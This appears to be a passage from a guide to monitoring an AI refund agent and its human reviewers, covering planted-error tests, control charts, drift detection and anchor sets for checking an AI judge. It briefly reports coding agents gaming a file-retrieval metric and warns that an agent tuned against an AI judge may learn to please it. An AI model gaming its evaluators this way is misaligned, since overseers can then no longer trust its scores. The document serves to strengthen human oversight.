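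*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for auditing as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of uncorrected errors below a set limit. The method selects cases using a proxy such as the AI's stated confidence. This suits an organization that wants to correct errors with few audits. For tracking a trend, simple random samples are easier to compare from month to month.

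### Planting errors in the queue

The shop can also measure the detection rate directly. Software takes a closed case with a known answer, swaps in a wrong proposal written in the agent's usual style, and puts it in a clerk's queue with the payment blocked. Of 50 planted errors, the clerks should catch about 40 if they work as they did at the start and about 17 if they have lapsed. The 95 per cent intervals for the detection rate would be 67 to 89 per cent in the first case and 22 to 48 per cent in the second.

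| Measure | Start | Agent improved | Reviewers lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 9.8% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Override accuracy | 82% | 55% | 80% |
| Errors in 400 audited acceptances | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Planted errors caught, of 50 | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| Typical review time | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's current mistakes. In the earlier example of a better model, most of the remaining errors were subtle ones, which clerks catch less often. If the shop kept planting errors in the old model's ratio of four obvious to one subtle, clerks would still catch 40 of 50 planted errors but only 57 per cent of the real ones. The blind audit shows which kinds of error clerks now miss, so it should supply the patterns for the next batch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,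 2022) reports that even some of the threat images airports plant in X-ray scans look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. People, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many of them containing a T, the students found more of the Ts in the regular displays and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mostly for the kind shown in the extra displays. The gain seems to have come from making targets look more common, not from the feedback.

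A shop that plants many errors of one type should expect its clerks to get better at finding that type, although checking refund claims is very different from searching for letters. Becker and colleagues raised the share of displays with a target from 10 per cent to as much as 25 per cent. Planting 50 errors over four weeks would raise the share of wrong proposals at the improved shop only from 3 to about 4 per cent.

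The same effect suggests a third explanation for the manager's 4.4 per cent. When an agent's errors fall from 10 per hundred decisions to 3, clerks may miss a larger share of them just because they are rarer. If detection fell to 60 per cent, the override rate would be 3.7 per cent, an audit of 400 would find about 5 errors, and clerks would catch 30 of 50 planted ones. Customers would still be better off than at the start, with 1.2 per cent of decisions wrong after review, down from 2.0 per cent.

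A test is also out of date once the model changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to catch false matches differed significantly between face recognition algorithms of comparable accuracy. Accuracy after review also affects escalation. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed it was 80 per cent instead of 90, 311 of their 496 policies sent every case to a person. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) argues for such tests over checklists that cover, for example, whether reviewers know they tend to trust AI too much. It also warns that good tests require expertise in studying people, which a small organisation may not have.

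Review time is easier to collect but measures only effort. A record of what the clerk opened may be a better guide. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial statements with planted defects and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 defective drafts, and a clerk may search differently from a language model. Still, a clerk who never opened the photograph can't have noticed that it showed a different kettle. Opening the evidence isn't always enough, since some of the programmers that Dissanayake and colleagues observed had evidence of a defect in front of them and misread it.

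### Holding the case mix fixed

Suppose the shop has a second desk, for furniture, where clerks override 2 per cent of the agent's decisions on easy cases and 20 per cent on hard ones. In March half the cases are hard, and the override rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20, or 11 per cent. In April the shop stops selling flat-pack wardrobes, so only a fifth of cases are hard. The rate drops to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6 per cent, although neither the agent nor the clerks have changed.

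The remedy is to calculate the rate for each category and combine the rates with the same weights every month. With March's weights, April's rate is still 11 per cent. Fixed weights can even reverse the apparent trend. If April's category rates had risen to 2.5 and 24 per cent, the ordinary rate would have been 6.8 per cent, which looks like an improvement on March, but the rate with March's weights would have been 13.3 per cent.

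These weights make the weekly figure vary twice as much by chance as the ordinary rate, because half the weight rests on a fifth of the cases. With 1,000 cases a week, of which 200 are hard, chance can move the weighted figure by about 3 points either way. The categories also have to come from facts such as price and product type. If the agent labels cases as hard, a new model could change the mix even if the customers stayed the same.

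To see how far the mix has moved, the shop can use the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to compare this year's loan applicants with those their model was built on. If *a*ᵢ is the current share of category *i* and *b*ᵢ its earlier share,

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)·ln(*a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)

The furniture desk's PSI is (0.8 − 0.5)·ln(0.8/0.5) + (0.2 − 0.5)·ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.14 + 0.27, or about 0.42. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is large. The rule fails with small samples. Two samples of 100 cases from an unchanged stream, spread over ten categories, will have an average PSI of nearly 0.2 by chance.

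The index doesn't detect changes inside a category, such as customers starting to send AI-generated photographs of cracked kettles. When the PSI is high, the manager should use fixed weights and check whether her audits cover the new cases.

### Deciding when a change is more than noise

Control limits mark how far a figure normally varies while the process stays the same. For a weekly rate *p* from *n* decisions, the traditional limits are

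*p* ± 3·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 decisions and an override rate of 9.8 per cent, the control limits are 7.0 and 12.6 per cent. A week at 4.4 per cent is far below the lower limit, so something has changed, though the chart can't show whether it was the agent or the clerks.

Many teams would then redraw the limits around the new average, at 2.5 and 6.3 per cent. In the shop where clerks have become less careful, the new limits would hide a decline in the agent's decisions. If the agent's error rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the override rate rises only to 6.1 per cent, which is inside the new limits, while missed errors reach almost 10 per cent of all decisions. If the clerks were still as careful as at the start, the same decline would raise the override rate to 13.7 per cent and set off the original alarm. The manager should redraw the limits only after an audit has explained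 the change.

She also has to decide how often to check the charts. A single chart with these limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. Checking eight charts weekly means 416 checks a year, with about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if the charts vary independently. Checking after every decision against a looser limit produces many more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common test with a nominal 5 per cent error rate after each new observation, and it raised an alarm in 75 per cent of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

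Li's alternative works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. An imaginary stake starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 as long as the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10 per cent, however often anyone checks. This method gave false alarms in 3 per cent of the same streams. An operator that monitors continuously needs a method like this, but a shop with one weekly chart does not.

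### When an AI judge scores the decisions

An AI judge is a language model that scores another system's output. It can score every refund for less than a small human audit costs, but its supplier can update it without telling anyone. If the average score drops, either the refunds got worse or the judge got stricter.

Li separates changes in the judge from changes in the agent with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these cases at regular intervals. Since the cases and the human scores stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. The refund shop could use 200 closed cases on which two senior clerks agreed. If the judge's pass rate falls from 92 to 86 per cent on live refunds and by about as much on the anchors, the judge has become stricter and the manager has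 no reason to change the agent.

Li tested this on streams built from chatbot answers that people had rated, swapping one Gemini model for another that scored slightly more generously. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, the method detected the swap in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the setup with 200 anchors detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. A few dozen anchors rescored occasionally therefore give little protection against a subtle change. The anchors also go out of date when the refund policy changes, because the human scores then reflect the old rules.

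When nearly every decision is right, high agreement between the judge and people is weak evidence that the judge can spot errors. At the improved shop, a judge that passed every accepted refund would agree with the auditors more than 99 per cent of the time without catching any wrong ones. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of two raters who each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. By chance alone they would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, which here is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. A direct measure is the share of known wrong decisions that the judge flags, which requires a test set with plenty of wrong decisions. Jarmak adds that people should keep reviewing ordinary, unflagged work, and that the log should include the judge's version, scoring rules and threshold.

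*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a team checks its LLM judge in practice. Each week, people label about 300 texts, drawn from those the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on new products. The team compares the judge's results with the spread among at least three human raters, so a week of difficult cases doesn't count against the judge. The judge stayed within that spread throughout a large online trial, but the human reviewers kept finding kinds of failure that the agreement figures didn't reveal.

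### Outcomes that arrive late

Complaints and disputed payments don't depend on anyone's scoring, but they take months to come in. Suppose the shop makes 4,000 decisions a month and 80 of them eventually lead to a justified complaint. In early April, January's decisions have drawn 70 complaints and March's only 25. A chart of complaints by month of decision will therefore always seem to show improvement in the most recent months. The shop should compare months by the complaints received within 30 days of each decision, and leave March off the chart until the end of April.

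*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how often AI-generated work has defects and how long people take to discover them, grouped by severity. It also proposes recording whether a person reviewed the work and how much AI helped with the review. These records help readers interpret the defect count, because a company that doubles its audits will find more errors in the same work. A longer time to discovery could mean that errors are harder to spot or that fewer people are looking.

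### Paying people for a number

If the manager rewards clerks for a low override rate, she encourages them to behave like the clerks in the lapsed version of the shop. If she rewards them for catching planted errors, they can catch more by overriding anything slightly doubtful. Suppose that, with the improved agent, this bonus raises the detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent and the false-override rate from 2 to 10 per cent. Before the bonus, clerks removed 24 errors per thousand decisions and introduced 19, assuming that overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. Now they remove 27 and introduce 97. Any test with planted errors should therefore include correct proposals from closed cases and count how many of those the clerks overrule.

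Individual scores are mostly noise at this scale. If ten clerks share 50 planted errors, each gets five, and a clerk who catches 80 per cent in the long run will catch three or fewer of the five about a quarter of the time. Airports use planted images to identify weak screeners and send them for training, but that takes far more tests per person. Young's method reports results only for groups of at least 50.

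The people who build the agent can game a measure without meaning to. Jarmak's tool for testing coding agents rewarded them for the share of relevant files they returned, so an agent could score a perfect 1.0 by returning every file in the project. Jarmak withdrew the rule a day after introducing it. Similarly, a refund agent that its developers tune against an AI judge may learn to write explanations that the judge scores highly. Jarmak advises keeping at least one measure that whoever wants the good result can't influence. In the shop, the team that tunes the agent shouldn't draw the audit sample, settle disputed answers or choose the anchors.

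### Reading the signals together

Most combinations of dashboard rows leave only two or three likely explanations, though no single row is enough to establish what happened. The interpretations below are untested inferences from the shop's arithmetic and the earlier cases. Before considering them, the manager should check whether the version changed on the date the figures moved.

| Signals | Likeliest explanations | Check that decides |
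|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall, audit errors fall, review time steady | Better agent, or easier cases | Fixed case weights, then the old agent rerun on current cases |
| Overrides fall, audit errors rise, review time falls | Clerks have stopped checking | Planted errors |
| Overrides fall, audit errors steady | Better agent with less careful clerks, or clerks who overrule fewer right answers | Planted errors mixed with correct proposals |
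| Overrides rise, audit errors steady | Worse or harder cases that clerks are catching, or clerks who overrule right answers | Blind audit of the overrides |
| Review time falls, overrides and audit errors steady | Clearer proposals, or a lapse that has not yet cost much | Planted errors, including subtle ones |
| Confidence rises, audit errors steady or rising | A model that states higher numbers, or the same wrong precedent in every run | Calibration on audited cases |
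| Citations rise, audit errors steady or rising | Precedents named but not used, or a mistake spreading through them | Reruns with precedents withheld |
| Agent latency rises, confidence falls | Harder cases, or a changed model or tool | The same saved cases rerun on the current system |
| Agent latency falls, overrides rise | An agent that skips steps, or a faster but weaker model | Intermediate steps compared on the same saved cases |
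| AI judge's score falls, audit errors steady | A stricter judge | Anchor cases rescored |
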